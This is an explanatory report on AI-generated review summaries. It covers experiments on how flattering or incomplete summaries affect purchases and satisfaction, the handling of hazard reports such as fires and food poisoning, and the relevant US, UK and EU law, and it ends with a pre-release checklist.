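Rollout studies usually use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose hotel ratings fall from 4.60 to 4.50 in cities with summaries, and from 4.60 to 4.57 in cities that don't have them yet. The estimated effect is −0.07, because the other 0.03 of the drop would presumably have happened anyway.

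### When a summary makes a bad review sound good

Alessa and colleagues tested whether summaries that make reviews more positive affect buying decisions. They took neutral or negative reviews that a model had summarized as positive, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, and had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries. Participants chose the product about 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% of the time after reading the original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

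The published abstract says people were "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 60% more likely. The figures may also measure something narrower than willingness to buy. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If so, 52% is close to an even split, and 84% is how often people preferred the product with the flattering summary over its rival.

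UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes of sentiment, so the gap isn't typical of AI summaries. In the first version of the study, only about 4% of each model's summaries of Amazon reviews turned a neutral or negative review positive. If those summaries raised the rate of buying by 32 percentage points and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be 1.3 points. The true average could be higher, since milder changes probably have some effect and two models added later changed the sentiment more often. The researchers say they don't know how often such changes in behavior occur. As in their other tests, each summary covered only one review.

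Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* mistakenly reported that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when people asked it about the products or their reviews. That figure (60.33% in the published paper) comes from a separate test about news. The researchers collected 2,801 political news stories published after the models' training data ended, wrote a negated version of each, and asked the models which were true. Under the strictest scoring, a model had to accept the true version and reject the false one, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Llama 3 8B did both for 21% of the new stories and 26% of older ones.

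The 60% figure cannot be used to estimate how often review summaries contain invented claims, because these models had to judge events they had never read about, whereas a model that summarizes reviews is given the text.

### When the summary and the reviews disagree

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing both a summary and some reviews affects how likely people are to buy a product. They hand-edited Amazon's review summaries for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, making a positive and a negative version of each that covered the same features. The 278 participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They rated how likely they were to buy it on a five-point scale three times: after reading the seller's description, after reading the summary, and after reading four customer reviews that were either all favorable or all unfavorable.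 Some participants always read the summary before the reviews, and the others always read the reviews first.

The researchers' regression implies the following average shifts in the direction of the summary, in points on that scale:

| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.21 |

A negative summary had more than four times the effect of a positive one when people read the summary first. This may be partly because the sellers' descriptions had already made people fairly willing to buy, which left less room for the ratings to rise. Shops usually put the summary above the reviews, where it has the most influence.

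When the two sources disagreed, the reviews had more influence. Participants left their purchase rating unchanged 24% of the time after reading conflicting reviews, but 48% of the time after reading a conflicting summary. So reviews can correct a misleading summary if people read them. In this experiment, though, the unfavorable reviews were already on the screen, so participants didn't have to look for them.

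Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. People answering a survey such as Murphy's may therefore underestimate how much they rely on summaries.

### What an "AI-generated" label does

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, describes the largest experiment on labels. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the researchers randomly divided 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales website, where the average price was about $62,000, into seven groups. One group saw no summary. The other six saw either a balanced summary, with strengths and weaknesses, or one with only strengths, and each type had no label, a label crediting a human editor, or a label crediting AI.

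The slides number the groups in two ways, so the balanced summary with an AI label is G3 in the description of the design and Group 4 in the results. The table identifies the groups by what users saw:

| Summary | Label | Users | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21,153 | 1,741 | 60 |
| Balanced | None | 21,722 | 1,752 | 70 |
| Balanced | Human editor | 21,807 | 1,709 | 97 |
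| Balanced | AI | 22,571 | 2,164 | 38 |
| Positive only | None | 21,830 | 1,934 | 85 |
| Positive only | Human editor | 21,824 | 1,905 | 110 |
| Positive only | AI | 21,727 | 1,768 | 87 |

Adding an AI label to a balanced summary increased appointments from about 2.5% to 3.0% of the cars that people viewed, but purchases fell from 70 to 38, even though the labeled group was slightly larger. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few purchases. If the purchases were independent, the data would be compatible with a fall of about 22% to 65%. On positive-only summaries, the label made almost no difference to purchases (87 compared with 85).

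Holtz warned that with so many groups, some comparisons will look striking by chance. He also thought the "paradox" of more appointments but fewer purchases might apply to only a couple of the groups. He suggested estimating the effects of the label and the type of summary across the whole experiment. Simply adding up the groups gives 36 purchases per 10,000 users for unlabeled summaries, 28 with an AI label and 47 with a human label. Crediting a human editor therefore appears to raise purchases more than crediting AI lowers them, but a shop can't honestly use the human label on a summary that AI wrote.

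Choi and colleagues suggest that buyers expect AI to have processed a large number of reviews systematically, so they take both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously. The strengths persuade them to see a dealer, and the weaknesses put them off when they have to pay. The label's effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the explanation is right, an AI label might also make a safety warning more convincing. The weaknesses in the published example were high costs and difficulty parking, so the experiment offers no direct evidence about warnings.

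Studies of other kinds of text have found different effects from labeling it as AI-written. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) found that people thought less of a review when told that AI had written it, whether or not this was true. The effect largely disappeared when people were also told that the review was based on a verified customer's experience, which suggests that they mainly suspected the review was fake. The same reassurance might help a shop's summary, since it is supposed to be based on real customers' reviews. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans and found that labels did not make the messages less persuasive.

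Jia, Chi and Chi (2024) ran three experiments on summaries of hotel reviews, with 764 people. Participants trusted a summary more if they thought a person had written it, and this trust made them more willing to book. But when the reviews were negative, the supposed author made no significant difference to their willingness to book. People may heed a complaint no matter who summarizes it, although the bookings in these experiments were imagined.

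### More sales or better decisions

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. Showing people AI summaries increased the purchase rate. It also led them to spend less effort on detailed reviews and look at more hotels instead. The summaries increased orders especially when they added something the reviews didn't already make obvious.

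Looking at more hotels could help someone find a better one, but reading fewer reviews makes them less likely to notice a report of food poisoning that the summary left out. The experiment measured browsing and sales, so it can't show which effect was larger.

Amazon's sales may have risen too. Wang and Wang, in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, followed 3,781 products from February 2023 to February 2024 and found that sales of products with summaries rose relative to those without after the feature arrived. Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so the researchers estimated them from each product's sales rank. They argue that sellers could not choose whether to have a summary, which removes one source of bias. Amazon could still have chosen products that were about to sell better anyway.

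Higher sales don't necessarily mean buyers chose well. In the car experiment, positive-only summaries led to 43 purchases per 10,000 users and balanced ones to 31, so a website that judged summaries by sales alone would hide the cars' weaknesses. The drop in purchases after an AI label also may not be a loss for buyers. Someone who decides against a car after learning that it is expensive to maintain may have made a good decision. Choi and colleagues did not report whether buyers were satisfied with their cars or whether the others were glad they hadn't bought one.

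*The Impact of AI-Generated Product Summaries on the Speed and Efficiency* (2025) found that summaries on two Chinese shopping sites made people decide faster and hesitate less. Faster decisions don't guarantee quality, because a buyer who hasn't seen a warning also has less reason to hesitate.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Summarization and Customer Decision-Making in E-Commerce*, came closer to testing understanding. In a controlled experiment, participants estimated products' prices and made simulated purchases, with or without AI summaries. Price estimates were slightly better with summaries, but the difference could have been due to chance. The summaries didn't significantly reduce the time people took, and participants who felt positive about AI bought less when they saw one. Estimating a price is only part of judging a product, and someone could do it well without knowing that the product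 is dangerous.

Higher sales also don't necessarily mean that buyers benefit. *How AI-Generated Summaries of Reviews are Reshaping E-Commerce With Competing Retailers?* (2025) models competing shops and finds that summaries can increase the total benefit to buyers and sellers while leaving buyers worse off, because prices rise.

A shop could track returns and customer ratings as well as sales to help show whether review summaries lead people to buy things they regret. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments at a large online retailer, which also tracked returns and ratings where detailed data were available. One of the AI tools, a chatbot that answered questions before purchase, raised sales by up to 16.3%. Returns and ratings did not get worse. None of the experiments tested review summaries.

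### Satisfaction after the stay

Two studies of hotels did examine what guests thought afterward, and they reached opposite conclusions. *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes one, which Yujie Wang and five colleagues published in *Tourism Management*. The Chinese travel site Ctrip began adding summaries in late 2023, at different times in different cities. The researchers compared hotels in five cities and found that guests' ratings became lower and more varied after the summaries appeared.

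A separate randomized experiment suggested a possible reason. People who read summaries slanted toward praise expected more from their trip, so an ordinary stay could disappoint them. The summaries had little effect on expectations about facts such as distance, which travelers can check on a map. It is harder to check before arrival whether the rooms are quiet and the staff are attentive.

*"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews on Tripadvisor, which had introduced AI summaries, with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia. On Tripadvisor, ratings rose and became less varied, mainly because fewer guests reported unsatisfactory stays. The researchers concluded that summaries helped people find hotels that suited them. The improvement was greater when Tripadvisor had more reviews to summarize.

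The conflict could reflect real differences between the sites or their summaries. It could also come partly from changes in who writes reviews. Nordqvist describes another study, of Tripadvisor hotels in Singapore, which estimated that summaries reduced the number of new reviews by 27.5%, with favorable reviews falling the most.

Such a change can lower the average rating even if no stay gets worse. Suppose 80 guests give a hotel five stars and 20 give it two, for an average of 4.4. If 28 of the satisfied guests stop writing reviews, the average falls to 4.17 and the ratings become more varied, as on Ctrip. This shows why a rating is an imperfect measure of satisfaction, though it doesn't explain the rise that Cheng and colleagues found. Asking a random sample of guests would avoid the problem if most of them replied.

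Average ratings are an even worse measure of harm. If one guest in a thousand falls seriously ill and gives one star instead of five, the hotel's average falls by only 0.004 stars. None of these studies of summaries reported injuries or illnesses as an outcome.

### A trial with a hidden fire

No published study appears to have tested how readers respond when a summary omits a safety warning. The closest is the experiment by Wang, Goyal and colleagues, in which some people saw a positive summary and negative reviews. The negative reviews of the camera described a stuck shutter and scratches, and the experiment did not compare dangerous faults with ordinary ones.

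A trial could use two invented chargers with similar prices and ratings. Each has 200 reviews, and one review of the first charger reports a fire. Participants choose a charger after seeing one of four versions of the first charger's page:

| Group | What appears above the first charger's reviews |
|---|---|
| No summary | Nothing |
| Omission | A favorable summary |
| Minor complaint | The same summary, plus "One of 200 reviewers says the color faded." |
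| Warning | The same summary, plus "One of 200 reviewers says it caught fire." |

The second charger's page would have an ordinary summary, except in the first group, which would see no summaries. Everyone could open the reviews, and the software would record which ones they opened. Comparing the group shown the warning with the group shown the minor complaint would separate the effect of the danger from the effect of adding any complaint. Comparing the group whose summary omits the danger with the group that sees no summary would reveal whether a summary makes people miss a danger they would otherwise have found.

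The researchers should record each participant's choice and then ask them whether any reviewer had reported a danger. They should also ask how likely a fire seems, because some people may wrongly conclude from the warning that one charger in 200 catches fire. The registered trial *Pocket Expert or Placebo?* is a useful model for scoring decisions. Its participants try to pick the best of five second-hand listings in each of nine tasks, some with an AI assistant's help, and the trial also measures how well they avoid scams.

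Each person should face only one hidden danger, because someone who has just noticed a fire report will probably look for another. Giving people a few ordinary choices first would help hide the study's purpose. Repeating the trial with other purchases, such as a stay at a hotel where a guest got food poisoning, would show whether the result applies beyond chargers.

The trial would need about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share choosing the first charger. Few people may find one safety report among 200 reviews, so comparing a summary that omits the report with no summary would take slightly more people. It would need about 430 per group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share who notice the danger.

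To test a confirmed fire warning, a shop could show it to every customer, randomly vary its wording or position, and compare purchases and returns. It shouldn't withhold the warning from some customers for comparison. Measuring injuries directly would be much harder. If one buyer in 10,000 had a fire, a test would need about 470,000 buyers per group for an 80% chance of detecting that a better warning had halved the rate.

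## Deciding what to show when a serious complaint is found

When a platform finds a review that blames a charger for a fire or a hotel's food for an illness, it usually has to decide what to show buyers before anyone knows the cause. It can confirm that the review reports a hazard by reading it, and it can often check order or booking records to confirm that the reviewer bought the charger or stayed at the hotel. Finding out whether the charger or the food was to blame may take laboratory tests or a court case, and people keep buying and booking in the meantime.

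### Five choices

| Choice | What the buyer learns | What a false alarm costs the seller | How fake hazard reviews could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the summary | Nothing, unless they read the reviews | Any sales the summary would have brought | A rival removes a favorable summary, or a seller removes its own unfavorable one |
| Add a warning with the number and dates of reports | What customers reported, how often and how recently | Possibly many sales, and some of its reputation | A few fake reports put a warning at the top of a rival's page |
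| Link to the reports | The details, if they follow the link | Some sales | Buyers who follow the link read invented accounts |
| Pass the report to a safety team or regulator | Nothing until someone acts | Time spent answering questions, and perhaps a pause in sales | False reports waste investigators' time |
| Do nothing | Nothing, unless they find the review | Nothing beyond the effect of the review itself | The summary doesn't change, but the fake review stays on the page |

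Tripadvisor says it withholds summaries after reports of death, drugging or sexual assault. This quickly removes a false reassurance such as "spotless", but buyers can't tell why the summary is missing and may assume the hotel has too few reviews. Withholding the summary is also more lenient towards a dangerous hotel than showing a warning.

Withholding summaries automatically could affect many harmless products. Suppose each has 500 reviews, and a search for serious complaints wrongly flags one harmless review in 1,000. If the errors are independent and one flag is enough to withhold a summary, about 39% of these products would lose their summaries. If a person or a stronger model first rejected 95% of the false alarms, about 2.5% would.

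A warning tells buyers the most, but a mistaken one does the most damage to the seller. Passing the report to a safety team tells buyers nothing at first, but the team may be able to compare it with returns and other complaints, or stop sales altogether. A platform can combine these choices in a sensible order:

1. Take down any statement that contradicts the report, such as "safe" or "spotless", and alert the safety team.
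2. Have someone check that the review describes harm from this product and look for signs that it is fake.
3. Publish a warning with the number of reports, their dates and a link to them.
4. Correct the warning if a report proves false, or if the seller shows that it has fixed the fault.

Doing nothing is right only if the check in step 2 finds no real report, for example because the fire was in the customer's old charger.

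### Telling a fake report from a real outbreak

*Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, notes that people often write fake negative reviews to undermine a business. There appears to be no documented case of someone inventing a hazard to change an AI summary, but a rule triggered by a single report would make this easy.

The CMA suggests looking for signs of fake reviews, such as a sudden spike in very negative reviews or several reviewers who share an internet address. A real outbreak of food poisoning at a hotel could produce both, because dozens of guests might fall ill in the same week and post their reviews over the hotel's Wi-Fi. Software that automatically discarded such reviews could hide the outbreak, so someone should investigate before deciding whether they are fake.

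Requiring several reports before showing a warning makes it harder to trigger a false one with fake reports, but it also delays real warnings. If a hotel gets 200 reviews a year and one in 200 reports a hazard, the first report arrives after about a year on average and the third after about three years. For severe hazards, one credible report should be enough to show a warning.

Proof of purchase is a better guard against fake complaints about hotels than about cheap products. A rival would spend $60 to post three fake reports as verified buyers of a $20 charger, while three stays at a resort could cost thousands. But the CMA says publishers shouldn't reject reviews just because the reviewer didn't buy the product, since it may have been a gift. A platform can treat a purchase record as evidence without requiring one, so that it doesn't reject a genuine report from someone burned by a charger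 they were given.

The CMA advises platforms investigating a suspicious review to consider steps to stop it from improperly affecting ratings and other information drawn from reviews. If the review reports a hazard, the platform could leave it out of the published count and withhold the rest of the summary. The investigation needs a deadline, or a seller could keep a true warning off the page by disputing it. The CMA also says publishers should not remove genuine negative reviews merely because the business objects.

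### Rewriting the Riu Palace summary

Tripadvisor's summary called the Riu Palace Santa Maria "popular with many travellers", with spacious rooms, restaurants that earn "rave reviews" and "spotless" cleanliness. Using the figures that Which? published, an editor could replace it with this:

> In fourteen reviews posted between December 2025 and April 2026, guests say at least one person in their party became seriously ill with food poisoning. Tripadvisor has not established the cause. [Link: read these 14 reviews.] The hotel's owner says outside consultants certify its hygiene standards. Other guests praise the spacious rooms and range of restaurants. Some report raw chicken, and flies and birds in the buffet food.

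The first sentence is true even if the hotel's food made nobody ill, because it reports only what guests wrote. "Fourteen guests got food poisoning" would state the illness and its cause as fact. "Guests allegedly fell ill" would make the reviewers sound less believable without telling the buyer anything more.

The rewrite leaves out the 102 mentions of food poisoning that Which? counted, because a mention isn't necessarily a case. It also leaves out the lawsuit and the deaths, because Which? did not attribute them to reviews on the page. Tripadvisor could include them in a separate notice that names its source.

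Tripadvisor could improve this version with information that Which? didn't publish. The 14 reports come only from one- and two-star reviews. Tripadvisor could search higher-rated reviews too and give the total number of reviews from the same months. It should also check the praise, which comes from its own summary, against the reviews.

The warning also fits in a summary of under 200 characters:

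> Fourteen reviews from December 2025 to April 2026 report serious illness, which guests blamed on food poisoning. The cause is unconfirmed. Other reviews praise the spacious rooms and choice of restaurants.

Careful wording reduces the legal risk of publishing a warning but doesn't remove it. Under English defamation law, for example, someone who repeats an allegation can be liable as if they had made it, although truth and public interest are defenses. A platform should therefore keep the reviews and a record of its checks, and invite the hotel to reply.

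### Whether links to the reviews are enough

Tripadvisor's defense is that readers can click through to the quotes behind each part of a summary or read all the reviews. US advertising law partly supports this. In its policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (1983), said that it considers whether the omitted information is available elsewhere. It cited a contest advertisement whose headline may have been misleading. The advertisement was acceptable because people had to read the full text to enter, and the text corrected any false impression.

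But a traveler can book a hotel without reading any reviews. The FTC also described a case about the grocery chain Giant Food, in which a fine-print disclaimer failed because few readers would bother to read it. FTC staff apply similar reasoning to star ratings in their answers to questions about reviews. They say that if employees' reviews noticeably raise a product's average, the business could be breaking the law even if each one discloses the connection, because shoppers might see only the stars.

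The links also don't help readers find complaints that the summary leaves out. A reader can click on "spotless" to see the quotes behind it, but if the summary doesn't mention illness, the reader can find reports of illness only in the full list of reviews.

Whether a link can make up for an omission from the summary should depend on what was left out. The FTC took this approach to advertisements in which Litton claimed that independent technicians preferred its microwave ovens. One fine-print note disclosed that the survey covered only technicians at agencies Litton had authorized, which the FTC considered too important for fine print. A second note said that the technicians serviced Litton and one other brand, and the FTC accepted fine print for that. By the same logic, a link is enough for complaints about dated decor, but a report of serious illness belongs in the summary itself.

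### US law: deception and the reviews rule

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's 1983 statement, which draws together earlier decisions, defines deception by three elements:

- a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead people;
- those people are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

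Nobody has to prove that a customer was actually deceived. It is enough that a claim or omission would mislead a significant minority of reasonable customers. The FTC generally treats claims and omissions about safety as material. The FTC (2016) later added that any information needed to prevent deception must be prominent and unambiguous.

But the FTC also says that leaving out information that would help buyers is not always deceptive. That depends on whether the rest of the text creates a false impression without it. A summary that calls a hotel spotless but omits dozens of reports of food poisoning is therefore easier to challenge than one that discusses only the view and the beds.

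A platform could reply that "spotless" is the guests' opinion, and the FTC generally doesn't pursue correctly stated opinions if people understand their source and limits. That defense is weaker if the summary misrepresents what guests think overall. Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2024), a film advertisement is deceptive if it quotes a critic in a way that doesn't fairly reflect the review. This is only an analogy, because a summary on a review page may not count as an advertisement. The analogy is closer for the positive-only summaries that Google puts in search advertisements.

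Quan and Shen argue that overly positive summaries may meet all three parts of the FTC's test. They want the agency to investigate summaries on several platforms and write transparency guidelines, and they doubt that disclosure alone would solve the problem. Their argument is plausible, but they measured only tone and did not test what readers believed. Their formula can also exaggerate the difference in tone. They cite a figure of up to 98% of consumers reading reviews before buying. This suggests that reviews matter to people, but it doesn't show that a slightly more positive summary changes their choices. A false reassurance about safety would make a stronger case than an average difference in tone.

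The FTC also has a rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 21, 2024. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025). Under one clause, a business that hides reviews of its own products because of low ratings or negative sentiment may not imply that the remaining reviews are all or most of those it received. The clause defines suppressed reviews as "not displayable", so it doesn't seem to cover a summary that omits a complaint while the review stays on the page.

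The FTC's staff take a similar view of sorting. Putting five-star reviews first doesn't break the rule, but making negative reviews hard to find could violate Section 5. The rule's ban on fake reviews exempts businesses that only host reviews, even if they calculate average star ratings. In their answers, which aren't binding, the staff don't say whether writing a summary counts as more than hosting.

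On July 7, 2026, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which mainly concerns companies that secretly steer their systems toward ideological goals. Spencer Fane's *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy* (2026) explains that hallucinations caused by technical limits would not violate Section 5 on their own, but overstating how rarely a system makes mistakes could. A platform that advertised its summaries as reliable would therefore take on more risk than one that published its error rate. The public comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

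### UK law covers review summaries by name

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 applies to "consumer review information", meaning information that comes from reviews or is influenced by them. The CMA's guidance gives "overall summaries" as an example. Since April 2025, businesses must not publish such information in a misleading way, and they must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove false or misleading information.

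These duties apply even to a small shop that publishes only its own customers' reviews, but what counts as reasonable depends on the risk, and the CMA expects more extensive measures when a risk is more serious or more common. It also says that publishers should not rely on users to police misleading information, which makes it hard for a platform to depend entirely on readers' common sense. The CMA's *Short guide for businesses* (2025) adds that a business can pay another company to monitor its reviews but remains responsible for taking its own steps.

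The guidance mentions AI summaries only in connection with fake reviews. A publisher that discovers fake reviews must make sure they no longer affect ratings, rankings or "AI-generated review summaries". A shop that deletes 50 fake five-star reviews therefore needs to rewrite the summary too, without waiting for the next scheduled update.

The law is less clear on summaries of genuine reviews that omit a danger. The CMA says publishing reviews can be misleading if important information is missing or hard to see. *Fake consumer reviews*, from the ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, lists giving positive reviews more prominence than negative ones as another example. Both descriptions seem to fit the Riu Palace summary, but they are about publishing reviews, and the CMA's examples of misleading review information involve fake reviews and paid rankings. No court or regulator appears to have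 ruled on an AI summary of this kind.

*Online reviews and endorsements* explains that the CMA can fine companies directly, and the Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. In March 2026 the CMA opened its first five investigations under the new law on reviews. Taylor Wessing (2026) lists concerns such as how businesses treat negative reviews and whether star ratings are inflated, but not AI summaries. The law firm also reports that the CMA had earlier sent advisory letters to 54 businesses, and that 90% of them made changes.

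### The EU's labeling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms. A July amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI but kept this date. However, systems already on the market have until December 2, 2026 to label what they generate, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert* (2026).

The article's duties don't all apply to a review summary in the same way. Companies that provide text-generating systems must mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. A chatbot such as Tripadvisor's Ollie must make clear that it is AI unless this is obvious. A company that publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must tell readers that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. It is debatable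 whether a summary of hotel reviews is a matter of public interest, so the law may not require a label that travelers can see.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026). The firm adds that companies can show they comply by following a code of practice completed in June 2026. Choi and colleagues point out that the US reviews rule has no general requirement to label AI text.

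A correctly labeled summary can still be inaccurate or leave out reports of a fire. The EU addresses such omissions through its older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits businesses from misleading consumers by omitting material information.

### Duties to report dangerous products

Reporting a danger to the authorities is a separate duty from warning buyers, and it depends on the company's role in the sale:

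| Place | Main law | Who must report, and when |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers, if they have information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death |
| European Union | General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturers, and online marketplaces that learn of an accident in which a product they listed harmed someone or posed a serious risk |
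| Great Britain | General Product Safety Regulations 2005 | Producers and distributors that know a product they supplied is unsafe |

US companies must report evidence that a product may be hazardous within 24 hours of obtaining it, though they can take a short time to investigate first. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) lists consumer complaints among the evidence they should evaluate. A single vague review may not be enough to require a report, but ten detailed accounts of the same charger catching fire probably would be. A shop that searches its reviews for hazards may therefore find information it has a legal duty to act on. Avoiding the search may not protect it, because a company can also be responsible for what it reasonably should have known.

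Marketplaces have disputed whether they count as distributors under US law. In July 2024 the CPSC ruled that Amazon was a distributor of products it stored and shipped for other sellers, and Amazon challenged the ruling in court. A website that only publishes reviews is less involved in the sale.

These laws cover products, not hotel stays, so they don't require Tripadvisor to report food poisoning at a resort. Tripadvisor could still alert the hotel and the local health authority.

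### Whether Section 230 protects a summary

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a customer's review falsely accuses a hotel, the hotel usually can't sue the website for displaying it. This immunity is separate from the hosting exemption in the FTC's reviews rule.

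It is an open question who provides the information in an AI summary. A platform could point to *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), in which a federal appeals court held that Yelp did not become the author of users' ratings by combining them into an overall star rating. The platform could argue that, by the same reasoning, it does not become the author of users' reviews by summarizing them faithfully.

But under the law, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is also a provider of it. A model selects what to mention and generates new sentences, so the platform that runs it may be partly responsible for the summary. The argument is strongest for hallucinations. If no reviewer mentioned a two-year warranty, the platform can't attribute the claim to another provider. With "spotless", the platform could say that some guests used the word, and a buyer could answer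 that the platform chose to present it as the overall verdict.

During the Supreme Court's hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 immunity might not cover content generated by AI. The court then decided the case without ruling on Section 230. A platform shouldn't assume it has the same protection for its summaries as for its customers' reviews.

### A release checklist

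None of these laws sets out a test that a summary must pass before publication. FBT Gibbons' *FTC's New Rule on Consumer Reviews* recommends that companies include AI summaries when they audit their review practices, but this is a law firm's advice, not a legal requirement. The checklist below assigns each failure to someone with the authority to fix it. At a small shop, one person may fill several of these roles.

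| Check before release | Who acts if it fails | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| The reviews support every statement | Summary editor | Deletes or corrects the statement |
| Words such as "many" match the counts, and the balance matches the reviews | Summary editor | Adds numbers or rewrites the summary |
| Someone has read every review that the hazard search flagged | Safety team | Holds the summary and reads the reviews by a fixed deadline |
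| The summary states each confirmed hazard report, with the number and dates | Safety team | Blocks release until the editor adds the warning |
| Nothing in the summary contradicts a hazard report | Safety team | Takes the statement down immediately, even if the investigation is unfinished |
| Fake reviews have no effect on the text or counts | Review-fraud team | Removes them and orders a new summary |
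| The company has made any safety report the law requires | Legal team | Reports to the regulator and tells the manufacturer |
| The text carries any AI label or marking the law requires | Legal team | Has the engineers add it before release |
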